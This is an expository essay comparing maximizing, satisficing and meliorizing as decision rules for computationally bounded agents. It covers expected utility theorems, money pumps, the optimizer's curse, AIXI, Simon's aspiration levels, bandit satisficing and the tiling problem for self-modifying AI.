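# Why maximizing, satisficing and meliorizing each fall short as rules for a bounded agent

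## What a rule for pursuing goals must do when computing is limited

Maximizing, satisficing and meliorizing are three rules an agent can follow for deciding what to do. A maximizer takes the best option open to it, a satisficer takes any option that is good enough, and a meliorizer keeps its current plan until it finds a better one. An agent here is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of goals, including people, companies and computer programs.

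An agent with unlimited computing power could evaluate every option and take the best, but real agents have to act before they have evaluated them all. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff compared maximizing, satisficing and meliorizing in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, a paper on AI programs that can rewrite themselves. They found each rule inadequate and concluded that nobody could yet state a suitable one, even in general terms.

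### Expected utility and the cost of computing it

In the standard model of decision, the agent has a set of possible actions. Each action can lead to several outcomes, and the agent assigns every outcome a probability, given the action. A utility function attaches a number to each outcome, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The expected utility of an action is the average of these numbers, weighted by the probabilities:

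EU(a) = Σ P(x | a) × U(x)

Here a is the action, the sum runs over all possible outcomes x, P(x | a) is the probability of x if the agent takes a, and U(x) is the utility of x.

The philosopher Michael Byron gives a racetrack example in *Satisficing and Maximizing*. A bettor with $10 can keep it, put it on Toodle-oo at 4:1, or put it on the long shot Beetlebaum at 24:1. Toodle-oo has a 20 percent chance of winning and would return $50; Beetlebaum has a 4 percent chance and would return $250. If utility is simply dollars, all three choices have an expected utility of 10, and the bettor has no reason to prefer any of them. Now suppose the bettor needs $200 by tonight and any smaller sum is useless. Utility is then 1 for having at least $200 and 0 otherwise, so the three expected utilities become 0, 0 and 0.04, and Beetlebaum is the best bet. As the wiki entry *Boundedly rational agents* points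 out, this calculation requires numerical utilities, not just a ranking of outcomes, because the agent has to combine its preferences with probabilities.

Most agents make more than one choice. A policy specifies what an agent does in each situation it may meet. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) represents a policy as a function from observations to actions, and includes the agent's memory in its observations. A policy has an expected utility, just as a single action does.

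The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes the perfectly rational agent of economic theory as one with complete information about its options, perfect foresight of their consequences, and the means to solve the resulting optimization problem. A bounded agent lacks at least the last of these, because its computing power and time are too limited to evaluate every option. For example, an agent with ten possible actions in each of thirty situations has 10³⁰ policies to choose from, and evaluating them all at a billion per second would take about thirty trillion years. If the situations do not affect one another, the agent can choose the best action for each separately, which takes only 300 evaluations. But planning problems rarely allow this shortcut, since what the agent does today usually changes what is worth doing tomorrow.

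A bounded agent also has to approximate the expected utilities it compares, and each approximation takes time and computation. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) observe in *Embedded Agency* that traditional models place the agent outside its environment, so that it can model the environment in every detail. A real agent is part of the world it reasons about, and its model has to fit inside that world. Bayesian inference, the exact method for revising probabilities in light of evidence, takes more computing than a bounded agent has.

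### The three rules on one example

A criterion of action is the condition an action must meet before the agent takes it. Let A be the set of options, which may be single actions, policies or programs.

- **Maximizing:** take option a only if EU(a) ≥ EU(b) for every b in A.
- **Satisficing:** take any option a for which EU(a) ≥ θ, where θ is a fixed threshold.
- **Meliorizing:** with c as the current plan and b as a newly found alternative, switch to b if EU(b) > EU(c); otherwise keep c.

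The maximizing condition refers to every option in A, so an agent cannot in general confirm that an option meets it without knowing something about all the others. Checking whether an option meets the satisficing condition takes one evaluation, but many options may meet it, or none, and it does not rank those that do. *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) gives the example of a traveller who will accept any hotel room up to $150, and so treats rooms at $149, $100 and $1 alike. The meliorizing condition compares only two options, and its result depends on the agent's history. A meliorizer whose current plan is worth 40 will switch to a plan worth 55, but one whose current plan is worth 60 will not.

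In a small example, six plans come to an agent's mind one after another, with expected utilities of 40, 55, 62, 70, 90 and 20. The agent is already following the first plan, but it learns the value of any plan, including the current one, only by evaluating it. Each evaluation reduces the agent's final utility by 5. The maximizer evaluates all six plans and adopts the one worth 90, which leaves 60 after a loss of 30. A satisficer with a threshold of 50 stops at the second plan and nets 45. A meliorizer with time for three evaluations moves from 40 to 55 to 62 and nets 47 after a loss of 15. The table adds two variations, one with a larger loss per evaluation and one with the order reversed, so that the agent starts from the plan worth 20.

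| Rule | Net at 5 per evaluation | Net at 15 per evaluation | Net at 5, plans in reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizing | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Satisficing, threshold 50 | 45 | 25 | 80 |
| Meliorizing, three evaluations | 47 | 17 | 75 |

With the plans in their original order, the maximizer does best as long as each evaluation subtracts less than 8.75 from an agent's payoff. Above that amount, the satisficer does best. At the lower deduction, reversing the order of the plans reverses the ranking, because the plan worth 90 now arrives second and the satisficer and meliorizer find it early. Yet the criteria as stated include neither the deduction for evaluating a plan nor the order in which plans arrive.

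The results also depend on each rule's settings. A satisficer with a threshold of 80 would stop at the fifth plan in the original order and net 65 with the smaller deduction per evaluation, more than the maximizer. But the satisficing rule gives the agent no reason to choose 80 over 50, and the meliorizing rule gives it no reason to stop after three evaluations. With a deduction of 15 per evaluation, an agent that kept its first plan without evaluating any would net 40, more than all three. To know that in advance, it would need some idea of how good the unexamined plans were likely to be and whether evaluating them would gain more than the deductions.

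### Where the comparison comes from

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did the research for the 2013 paper themselves, then refined it at two workshops held by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organization in Berkeley, California. They worked with Paul Christiano and Mihály Bárász at the first, in November 2012. For the second, from 3 to 24 April 2013, MIRI (2013) planned to have eight more participants join these four for the first nine days, after which the four would continue alone. Someone at the April workshop suggested the word "meliorizing". The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had earlier described a similar rule, in which a program replaces itself with a rewritten version once it can prove that doing so is an improvement.

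Yudkowsky's post *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* introduced a June 2013 draft that discusses limited computing in section 8. He summarized that section in one line: "maximization is impossible, satisficing is too weak and Schmidhuber's swapping criterion is underspecified." Much of the draft concerns a problem in logic. Because of a theorem by Martin Löb, an agent that acts only on what it can prove has trouble proving that a successor with the same proof system is trustworthy. According to the abstract, reproduced in MIRI's *New Research Page and Two New Articles* (2013), the draft offers a partial way around this problem and leaves open what criterion a self-modifying agent should use when it reasons with probabilities.

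In the same post, Yudkowsky defends work on idealized agents with an argument about chess. He argues that being able to describe a perfect player with infinite computing power leaves someone very far from building Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, but that anyone who cannot describe even the infinite player is confused about chess and has no hope of designing a bounded one. With unlimited computing, and setting aside whether the agent has the right goals, the choice between the three rules looks easy, since the agent should take the option with the highest expected utility. The missing piece is a similarly general rule for an agent that has to stop searching at some point.

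Arbital's *Other-izing (wanted: new optimization idiom)*, a page in an online encyclopedia of mathematics and AI alignment, calls the search for a fourth rule the "other-izer" problem, after the "-izer" in maximizer, satisficer and meliorizer. According to the page, the rule must suit an agent with limited resources, produce behaviour that is acceptable in, for example, an AI built to carry out limited tasks, and remain stable when the agent changes itself. Ideally, it would also have an adjustable setting for how hard the agent optimizes.

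### Tests for a rule

First, the agent must be able to compute what the rule requires. Literal maximizing meets this requirement only in very simple cases. A satisficer or a meliorizer can at least carry out each step, although a satisficer may search for a long time if its threshold is high.

A rule must also keep the agent from throwing away value that its owner cares about when it could keep that value with little sacrifice. Waste has to be judged by what the owner values because, by satisficing's own standard, any result over the threshold is a success. The judgment should also include the value used up by computing. In the six-plan example, where each evaluation deducts 15, the maximizer finds the best plan on the list but ends up with no net value. An agent that stops early may miss a better plan and still end up with more net value.

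The third test is whether the rule survives self-modification. A program's instructions are stored as data, so a program with access to its own files can edit them. Demski and colleagues give the physical example of a robot that alters its own circuitry with a soldering iron. They model self-modification as an action that forces particular responses to particular later observations. The same issue arises when an agent builds a second agent and hands over the work, so "successor" here means either the modified agent or the new one. The agent judges creating a successor by the same criterion as any other action. Saying that it "approves" a successor means only that creating the successor meets that criterion.

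Goals tend to survive this process. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, imagines offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he judges the pill by the values he has now. For the same reason, an agent that cares only about paperclips will build successors with the same goal.

An agent's rule for pursuing its goals is less secure. A criterion of action is reflectively consistent if an agent using it can approve a successor that uses the same criterion. It is reflectively stable if the agent approves only such successors. *Reflective stability*, another wiki entry, defines the stronger condition as one in which the agent's present way of thinking makes any other way of thinking seem unacceptable.

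The six-plan example shows how a rule can be reflectively consistent without being reflectively stable. Suppose an agent expects a long run of choices identical to that one, with the plans in the same order, and can hand them all to a successor that follows any of the three rules. At 5 per evaluation, a maximizer would net 60 on each choice, a satisficer 45 and a meliorizer 47. A satisficer content with a net result of 40 can approve another satisficer, which makes its criterion reflectively consistent, but it can also approve a maximizer, so the criterion is not reflectively stable. A meliorizer that expects 47 from its own rule would switch to the maximizer's 60. Arbital makes both of these points in general terms. The example also suggests that at 15 per evaluation, a maximizer that counted its own computing against its results would hand over to the satisficer, for a net 25 instead of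 0.

"Reflectively consistent" is used in different ways. *Not all non maximisers become maximisers*, a post on the search for "other-ising" designs, argues that satisficers are not reflectively consistent, since a satisficer will in some situations prefer to become a maximizer. That standard requires the agent to prefer staying as it is, whereas the definition above only requires that it can approve a successor of its own kind.

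It matters whether a rule persists because any assurance about an agent's behaviour rests on an analysis of the rule it follows. If a satisficer turns itself into a maximizer, or builds a maximizing component for part of its work, an analysis of satisficers no longer describes the running system. Because small risks accumulate, Yudkowsky argued in the 2013 post that self-modifications should not each carry an independent chance of disaster. If every rewrite had an independent 1 percent chance of corrupting the agent's goals, the goals would have only about a 37 percent chance of surviving a hundred rewrites.

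Researchers call the desired persistence tiling, by analogy with a tile repeated across a floor. A property tiles if it passes from an agent to its successors because none of them wants to change it. Demski and colleagues define this in terms of trust, where one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the opportunity. Such a claim only makes sense for a stated set of possible modifications. They also warn that a desirable property seldom tiles on its own, because every other property used to argue that it tiles must persist too. For instance, a threshold of 50 means little if a successor measures utility on a different scale.

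Limited computing makes this kind of trust harder to obtain. An agent that could predict everything its successor would do could check each action, but it would already have done the successor's thinking and would have little use for a more capable one. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore required that an agent be able to trust a successor without predicting its exact actions. They called this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. The entry on *Vingean reflection* illustrates it with Deep Blue. The programmers did not know which moves Deep Blue would make against Kasparov, but they knew how it searched through possible continuations of a game, and from that they could conclude that it would try to win and would reason effectively about how to do so. An agent that approves a successor this way has to rely on general facts about how the successor chooses, including the successor's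 criterion of action.

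## Maximizing expected utility

The best argument for maximizing comes from theorems showing that if an agent's preferences are consistent in certain ways, they match those of an agent that ranks its options by expected utility. This holds even if the agent has no utility function in mind and does no arithmetic.

### The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved the best known of these theorems in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) lists four axioms:

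- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, it remains so when the agent mixes each of them, in the same proportion, with a third lottery C.

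An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if the agent ranks all lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. Only the function's zero point and unit are arbitrary, as with a temperature scale. For example, suppose someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If we set the utility of Amsterdam to 0 and that of Cardiff to 1, the utility of Bangkok must be 3/4.

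Most real choices do not come with known probabilities. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved a theorem that does not require them. In Savage's framework, an act assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world. Going out without an umbrella, for instance, leads to a pleasant walk if it stays dry and a miserable one if it rains. Savage gave six axioms for preferences between acts, including a close relative of independence called the sure-thing principle. An agent that satisfies them ranks acts by expected utility, and its preferences determine both its probabilities and its utilities. Savage reasoned that someone who would rather stake a prize on heads than on tails must think heads more likely.

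### Why violating the axioms can lead to sure losses

An agent that violates the axioms may end up paying for something it could have kept for free. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines a job candidate in 1955 who holds a contract for a full professorship at $5,000. The candidate prefers this post to an associate professorship at $5,500, and prefers the associate post to an assistant professorship at $6,000, but prefers the assistant post to the full professorship because it pays much more. A dean who charges $20 for each change of contract can move the candidate from full professor to assistant, then to associate, then back to full professor, leaving the candidate with the original contract and $60 less.

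A candidate who saw the whole sequence coming could stop after the first trade, so Gustafsson rearranges the offers. The dean first offers to end the talks at once for a small fee, leaving the candidate with the full professorship. If the candidate refuses, the dean offers the associate post for free, and if the candidate refuses that too, the assistant post for free. The candidate reasons backward. At the last offer, the candidate would take the assistant post over the full professorship. The second offer is therefore a choice between the associate and assistant posts, and the candidate would take the associate post. That makes the first offer a choice between the associate post and the full professorship minus a fee, so the candidate pays the fee and loses money despite looking ahead.

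Gustafsson finds compelling money-pump arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence, but only something close to one for continuity. These arguments show that an agent that violates one of these conditions would lose in some possible situation, but an agent that never faces that situation may lose nothing. Related Dutch book arguments show that an agent whose probabilities break the laws of probability will accept a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. *There are no coherence theorems* points out that Dutch book arguments constrain beliefs, not preferences.

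Independence is the axiom people most famously violate without feeling they have made a mistake. In a version of the economist Maurice Allais's example, many people prefer a guaranteed $2,400 to a lottery with a 33 percent chance of $2,500, a 66 percent chance of $2,400 and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 33 percent chance of $2,500 to a 34 percent chance of $2,400. If $0 has utility 0, the first preference requires 0.34 × U($2,400) to exceed 0.33 × U($2,500), and the second requires the reverse, so no utility function can fit both. Some philosophers conclude that rationality does not require independence, while others think the outcomes need a fuller description, since getting nothing feels worse to someone who has turned down a guaranteed $2,400.

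### What the theorems leave out

Even if every axiom is granted, the theorems constrain an agent's preferences but give no procedure for finding the best act. Suppose a chess player assigns utility 1 to a win, 0.5 to a draw and 0 to a loss. To be consistent, the player must prefer a move that wins 60 percent of the time and loses the rest over a move that always draws. But the player still has to find out which move, if any, wins 60 percent of the time. Preferences can also be consistent but useless. For example, an agent that is indifferent between all lotteries satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms.

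Savage's theorem assumes even more preferences than an agent could need. With 20 states and 5 outcomes there are 5²⁰ acts, or about 95 trillion, and the theorem assumes that the agent ranks them all. Many of these acts make no sense, such as one that leads to a rain-soaked walk on a dry day. Partly for this reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy expresses doubt that the theory can both describe rational preferences and guide decisions in the real world.

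### The cost of guaranteeing the best choice

To guarantee that it has chosen the best option, an agent needs the correct value of every option, or at least a proof that no other option is better. A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, so the next two moves, one by each player, can go about 900 ways, and the next ten can go about 590 trillion ways. If each player makes 40 moves, there are about 10¹¹⁸ possible games. The mathematician Claude Shannon made a similar estimate, 10¹²⁰, in 1950. A computer that examined a billion games per second would need more than 10¹⁰⁰ years to get through them all.

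Once a program has found one strong reply to a move, it can often discard the move without examining the other replies. In the best case, this reduces the number of games it must examine to about the square root, or 10⁵⁹. A program could also store its results and reuse them when different sequences of moves lead to the same position, but chess has more than 10⁴⁴ legal positions.

Computer scientists count an algorithm as fast if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a fast algorithm can solve, and the class NP contains those for which a fast algorithm can check a proposed solution. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities is NP-hard. Ten cities allow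 181,440 round trips, and twenty allow about 60 quadrillion.

If P equals NP, every problem in NP has a fast algorithm in this sense. Most researchers believe that the two classes differ. But nobody has proved it since the question arose in 1971, and mathematicians have shown that several families of proof techniques cannot settle it (Maier, 2026, *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*). On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Researchers had long regarded it as a warm-up for P ≠ NP, according to Aaronson (2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*). The original question was still open five days later (The News International, 2026, *AI and P vs NP problem*).

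The objection to maximizing would hold even if P equalled NP. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved, without assuming that P and NP differ, that for chess extended to boards of any size, the time needed to compute perfect play grows exponentially with the size of the board.

These results concern exact solutions in the worst case, so they don't rule out good approximations. When a detour is never shorter than the direct route, an algorithm Nicos Christofides described in 1976 quickly finds a round trip at most 50 percent longer than the shortest. An agent that uses this algorithm may do well, but it is not following the maximizing criterion, which accepts only the shortest trip.

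### Logical omniscience

The rules of chess determine whether perfect play from the opening position leads to a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. Someone who knows the rules has all the information needed to answer the question, and lacks only the computation. Standard expected utility theory cannot represent this kind of ignorance. It assumes logical omniscience, meaning that the agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. By the laws of probability, every logical truth has probability 1, however long its proof.

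Hertwig and Kozyreva note that the economist Herbert Simon criticized this assumption in 1955, along with the assumption that a decision maker can represent every relevant future state of the world. Simon later wrote that the classical theory deserved a place in Platonic heaven but had none in the real world.

Assuming logical omniscience also hides the central problem of a bounded agent, which is how much to think. A logically omniscient agent gains nothing from a calculation because it already knows the result. For a bounded agent, a calculation is an action that uses time or other resources and has an uncertain benefit. The agent may reasonably assign a probability of 0.1 to each possible value of the quadrillionth decimal digit of pi, and use some of its resources to find out which is correct.

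Those probabilities break the rules, since logic gives one digit probability 1 and the rest 0, and someone who had computed the digit could win money from the agent. But Gustafsson's arguments exclude exploiters who know more than the agent does, on the grounds that losing to a better-informed opponent need not be irrational. It seems fair to also exclude opponents who have only computed more. If so, the threat of sure losses gives a bounded agent little reason to consider its ignorance of distant digits irrational.

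### AIXI and AIXItl

In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter gave an exact definition of full maximization for an agent, which he called AIXI, that starts knowing almost nothing about its environment. At each step AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward. Its goal is to collect as much total reward as possible over a fixed period.

AIXI treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about how its environment works. A program q that is ℓ(q) bits long starts with weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), so simpler hypotheses count for more. A 10-bit program has weight 1/1,024, and a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million. AIXI discards the programs that do not reproduce its observations and rewards so far. For each action, it then uses the weights of the remaining programs to calculate the total reward it expects, assuming that it also chooses its later actions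 optimally. It takes the action with the highest expected total.

No computer can run AIXI. Some programs run forever without producing the next observation, and no algorithm can identify all of them, as Alan Turing showed in 1936. Hutter therefore also defined AIXItl, which uses only decision-making programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps per action. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will obtain. AIXItl first searches all proofs up to a certain length and keeps the programs proven never to overestimate their own results. For each action, it then runs all the programs it has kept and follows the one with the highest estimate.

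AIXItl does at least as well, by its own measure of expected reward, as any program within the limits that has a short enough proof of this kind. But each action takes on the order of t × 2^l steps, in addition to the initial search through proofs. If l is 100 bits, about twelve characters of text, and each program runs for a single step, a computer performing a billion steps per second could need 40 trillion years for one action. AIXItl is computable, but an agent limited to t steps per action, as those programs are, could not use it.

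### The 2013 objection

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff raised another difficulty for a maximizer that builds a successor. The maximizing criterion allows the agent to build a successor only if no other option has a higher expected utility. The agent must therefore show that this successor leads to the best score it could have obtained by any means, including building a different successor or doing the work itself.

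Suppose an agent is choosing between two designs for a chess program. It can prove that the first will win at least 80 percent of its games and the second at least 70 percent. The second could still be better, because both figures are minimums and it might win 95 percent. To approve the first design, a maximizer would also need an upper limit on the win rate of the second and of every other design it could have built.

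The Vingean principle makes such limits hard to obtain, because the builder has to judge a successor without predicting its exact actions. The builder may be able to conclude that the successor will do well from general facts about how it chooses. But to show that nothing else could do better, the builder has to know about all the successors it could have built instead, any of which might find actions the builder has not thought of.

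The difficulty mostly disappears with unlimited computing power. If the successor is certain to choose the best available option, shares its builder's goal and can do everything its builder can, the builder cannot do better by acting for itself. *Understanding Trust* (2025) proves tiling theorems for maximizers under particular assumptions, but the 2013 objection concerns an agent that cannot verify that its successor will choose the best option.

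### Maximizing over estimates

A defender of maximizing can reply that nobody means the rule so literally. A bounded agent can estimate the value of the options it has thought of and take the one with the highest estimate. Chess programs do roughly this when they search some moves ahead, estimate the value of the positions they reach, and play the move that scores highest. They defeat world champions while examining far fewer than 10¹¹⁸ games.

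This method is workable, but it does not specify which options the agent should consider. In the example of six plans worth 40, 55, 62, 70, 90 and 20, an agent that considers only the first plan and adopts it has maximized over the options it considered. So has an agent that considers three plans and takes the one worth 62, or one that considers all six and takes the one worth 90. All three agents satisfy the revised rule, although their results differ greatly.

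If the agent also maximizes when choosing which plans to consider, this second decision has more options than the first, because six plans can form 64 sets and twenty plans more than a million. The agent would then have to decide how many of those sets to consider, which is a third decision of the same kind. One way to stop this regress is to ask which program would perform best on the agent's hardware, with its thinking time included in the score.

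The option with the highest estimated value also tends to be worth less than its estimate, because an option is more likely to rank first when its value is overestimated. This happens even if the estimates are unbiased, meaning that for each option the errors average out to zero. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) measures these errors against an option's true value, which it defines as the value an analyst would find with unlimited time, money and computing power.

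Ben-Haim (2019) gives a short proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. Let w be the option with the highest estimate and b the option that is truly best. Since w's true value is no higher than b's, and w's estimate is no lower than b's, the agent overestimates w by at least as much as it overestimates b. The overestimate of b averages zero because the estimates are unbiased, so the overestimate of w must average zero or more.

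The effect can be large. If ten options are all truly worth 0 and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will be about 1.54 on average. This average rises with the number of options, from 0.56 with two to around 2 with thirty and nearly 5 with a million. If making each of the ten estimates reduces the agent's utility by 0.1, the agent will believe on average that it has gained 0.54 when it has actually lost 1.

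The overestimate shrinks if the options really differ in value. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper gives figures for three options whose true values are evenly spaced, again with a standard deviation of 1 for the errors:

| Gap between neighbouring options | Average overestimate of the chosen option | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
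| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The effect is also smaller when the estimates share an error. If an oil company compares several ways to develop a field and has overestimated the amount of oil in it, all of its estimates will be too high, and the mistake will do less to favour one plan over another.

An agent can overestimate the option it picks and still choose well. When all ten options are worth 0, it loses nothing whichever it picks. But it can choose badly when some estimates are much less reliable than others. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box has an accurate label of 50. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but their labels include large random errors, and the highest label is 60. An agent that picks the box with the highest label gets 45 coins instead of 50.

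Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, a probability distribution that describes how good such options usually are. If true values have mean m and standard deviation τ, and an estimate V has an error with standard deviation σ, both normally distributed, the revised estimate is:

m + (V − m) × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Suppose options usually have a value of about 50, with a standard deviation of 10. Taking this prior into account lowers an estimate of 70 with a standard error of 5 to 66, and an estimate of 75 with a standard error of 15 to about 58, so the first option becomes the better choice. If all the estimates are equally reliable and have the same prior, the revision lowers the winning estimate but doesn't change the order.

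This correction removes the overestimate if the prior and the error sizes are right, but those are hard to get right. Ben-Haim asks where the agent is supposed to find these distributions. Companies face this problem in practice when they test many product changes and keep the apparent winners. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) warn in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that the results of Bayesian corrections depend heavily on the choice of prior, arguably even more so when the same data are used to pick the winner and to measure it.

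A bounded agent needs the same kind of prior to decide whether to evaluate another plan, and the maximizing criterion does not provide one. Savage's theorem derives probabilities from an agent's preferences, but only if the agent already has consistent preferences over every possible act.

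## Satisficing

A satisficer can stop searching without knowing how good the unexamined options are likely to be. Herbert Simon developed the idea of satisficing in the 1950s, partly to describe how people choose and partly to suggest how they could choose well with the information and computing power they have.

### Search and aspiration levels

Simon encountered the problem in Milwaukee in 1934 and 1935, while studying how the city ran its playgrounds. The school board and the public works department kept disagreeing about how to divide money between maintaining the grounds and supervising children's play. According to textbook economics, they should have shifted money from one to the other until an extra dollar did as much good in either. Simon (1978) explained in his Nobel lecture that they could not do this because they had no way to measure how much good a dollar did.

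In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon proposed that people look through their options one at a time and take the first that meets an aspiration level, a payoff they regard as good enough. He later called this satisficing. In one of his examples, a person selling a house would be satisfied with $15,000. The rule would have the seller accept either $16,000 or $25,000, though a rational seller would prefer $25,000. Simon defended the rule by arguing that the seller may have to accept or reject each offer before the next one arrives, and so never gets to choose between the two.

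The aspiration level changes with experience, rising when satisfactory options are easy to find and falling when they are hard. A chooser who finds nothing satisfactory can also look for options beyond those considered so far. Simon thought that a persistent chooser would mostly widen the search, while a less persistent one would mostly lower the aspiration level.

He tried this kind of search on two chess positions from the middle of a game. There are about 10²⁴ possible sequences of eight moves by each player. He looked for a line of play that led to a clearly won position, then checked the opponent's replies, and needed to examine fewer than 100 sequences. How much this shortens the search depends on the game, because the player must recognize a good share of the winning positions as won.

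A satisficer stops searching once it finds an adequate option, regardless of how good the others are. It therefore avoids the difficulty that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff raised for maximizers, which must show that no alternative is better before they can approve a successor. For example, a satisficer that requires a 75 percent win rate can approve a chess program given a proof that the program will win at least 80 percent of its games.

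Still, an option that is easy to check can be hard to find. Finding a round trip shorter than a given length through a set of cities is NP-hard, as is finding the shortest one, so a satisficer with a demanding threshold may search as long as a maximizer.

Simon also worked out how a seller with full information should set the acceptance price. Each day, it should equal the amount the seller would expect to get by waiting and setting the best prices from then on. Suppose one offer arrives each day, every amount between $10,000 and $20,000 is equally likely, and the seller must take whatever comes on the last day. The last offer will be $15,000 on average, so on the day before, the seller should accept anything above $15,000. That gives an even chance of selling that day, for $17,500 on average, and an even chance of waiting and getting $15,000 on average. The average of the two, $16,250, is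 the acceptance price two days before the last day. The same calculation gives about $16,950 for the day before that.

This seller uses a threshold but is maximizing expected revenue, and so needs to know the probability of every offer on every remaining day. Simon expected a real seller to start with a high price, watch the offers and adjust, without calculating any probabilities. In his Nobel lecture he suggested that choosing with an adjustable aspiration level might, in the long run, be equivalent to optimal choice once search costs are counted. He valued satisficing mainly because people could do it with incomplete information and a reasonable amount of calculation.

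Simon counted some kinds of optimization as satisficing too. A factory with unpredictable orders can keep its production steady by holding stock, but finding the best schedule usually takes too much computing. If the managers assume all the costs are quadratic, meaning they grow with the square of quantities such as the stock held, the best scheduling rule becomes easy to compute. Although optimal for the simplified factory, that rule is at best satisfactory for the real one.

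### Learning which actions are good enough

Computer scientists have since defended satisficing more formally using bandit problems, named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. In a bandit problem, an agent chooses repeatedly from the same set of actions and learns how rewarding each action is by trying it. Much of the research is on algorithms that eventually settle on the best action. *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning* (Russo and Van Roy, 2018) shows that settling on the best action can be a poor aim for an agent that cares about its rewards in the meantime.

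In the paper's simplest example, an action gives the same reward every time, and the agent considers every reward between 0 and 1 equally likely. With a million actions, the agent has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of having tried the best one after 100 tries. But if it accepts any action with a reward of at least 0.99, it needs only about 100 tries on average to find one, even with a billion actions.

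Russo and Van Roy also measure the difference in bits of information. Identifying the best of a million equally promising actions takes about 20 bits, and the best of a billion about 30. By their formula, identifying the first action that comes within 0.01 of the best takes about 8 bits, no matter how many actions there are.

How much an agent gains by settling depends on how much it values early payoffs. Russo and Van Roy multiply the loss at step t by αᵗ, where α is a discount factor slightly below 1, and compare two algorithms. Thompson sampling chooses each action with the probability that it is the best one, given the results so far. When there are far more actions than the agent could try, it keeps moving on to new ones, because something better almost certainly remains untried. Its total discounted loss is 1/(2(1 − α)). A satisficing version settles for the first action with a payoff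 of at least 1 − ε, and it loses at most 1/√(1 − α) if ε is well chosen. With α = 0.99, the losses are 50 for Thompson sampling and at most 10 for the satisficing version. With α = 0.9999, they are 5,000 and at most 100.

The best ε minimizes the agent's total loss. The search takes about 1/ε tries, each yielding about 0.5 less than the best action, so the agent loses about 1/(2ε) while searching. After that, it loses ε/2 per step on average, which adds up to at most ε/(2(1 − α)). The sum is smallest when ε = √(1 − α), so the agent should accept a payoff of at least 0.9 when α = 0.99 and at least 0.99 when α = 0.9999. These thresholds depend on the discount factor and the agent's beliefs about payoffs, which the satisficing rule doesn't include. Success here also means losing little compared with the best action, so the result supports satisficing as a method for an agent that still aims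 to get as much as possible.

Other researchers fix the threshold in advance and count only how far the agent falls short of it. According to *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (2015), an agent that accepts a fixed chance of being wrong about which actions are good enough can keep its expected loss below a fixed limit, however long it continues. If the agent insists on the best action, its expected loss must grow with the logarithm of the number of steps. *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits* (2024) presents an algorithm that keeps the expected shortfall constant and also makes very large shortfalls very unlikely. Algorithms that achieve logarithmic growth against the best action cannot offer the second guarantee. *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits with Knapsacks* (2026) extends this work to agents with limited resources.

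The constant limit on the shortfall requires at least one action with a payoff strictly above the threshold, and it generally disappears if payoffs can change at unknown times. Zhang, Zhu and Xie (2026), in *On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization*, proved that a single such change is enough to make the lowest achievable shortfall grow with the logarithm of the number of steps. After a run of bad results, an agent that has settled on an action must decide whether the action has become worse or was just unlucky. An agent that gives up too readily abandons good actions, but waiting for strong evidence may keep it on a bad one for a long time. The constant limit returns if one action always stays above the threshold and no good-enough action ever drops below it.

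Measuring only shortfalls also hides losses above the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and two actions yield 0.6 and 0.9. An agent that takes the worse action 10,000 times has a shortfall of zero but has given up 3,000 units of payoff. With a threshold between 0.6 and 0.9, only the better action would be good enough, and satisficing would be equivalent to optimizing, as *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) points out. But setting the threshold there requires already knowing roughly what the best two actions yield.

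### The waste objection

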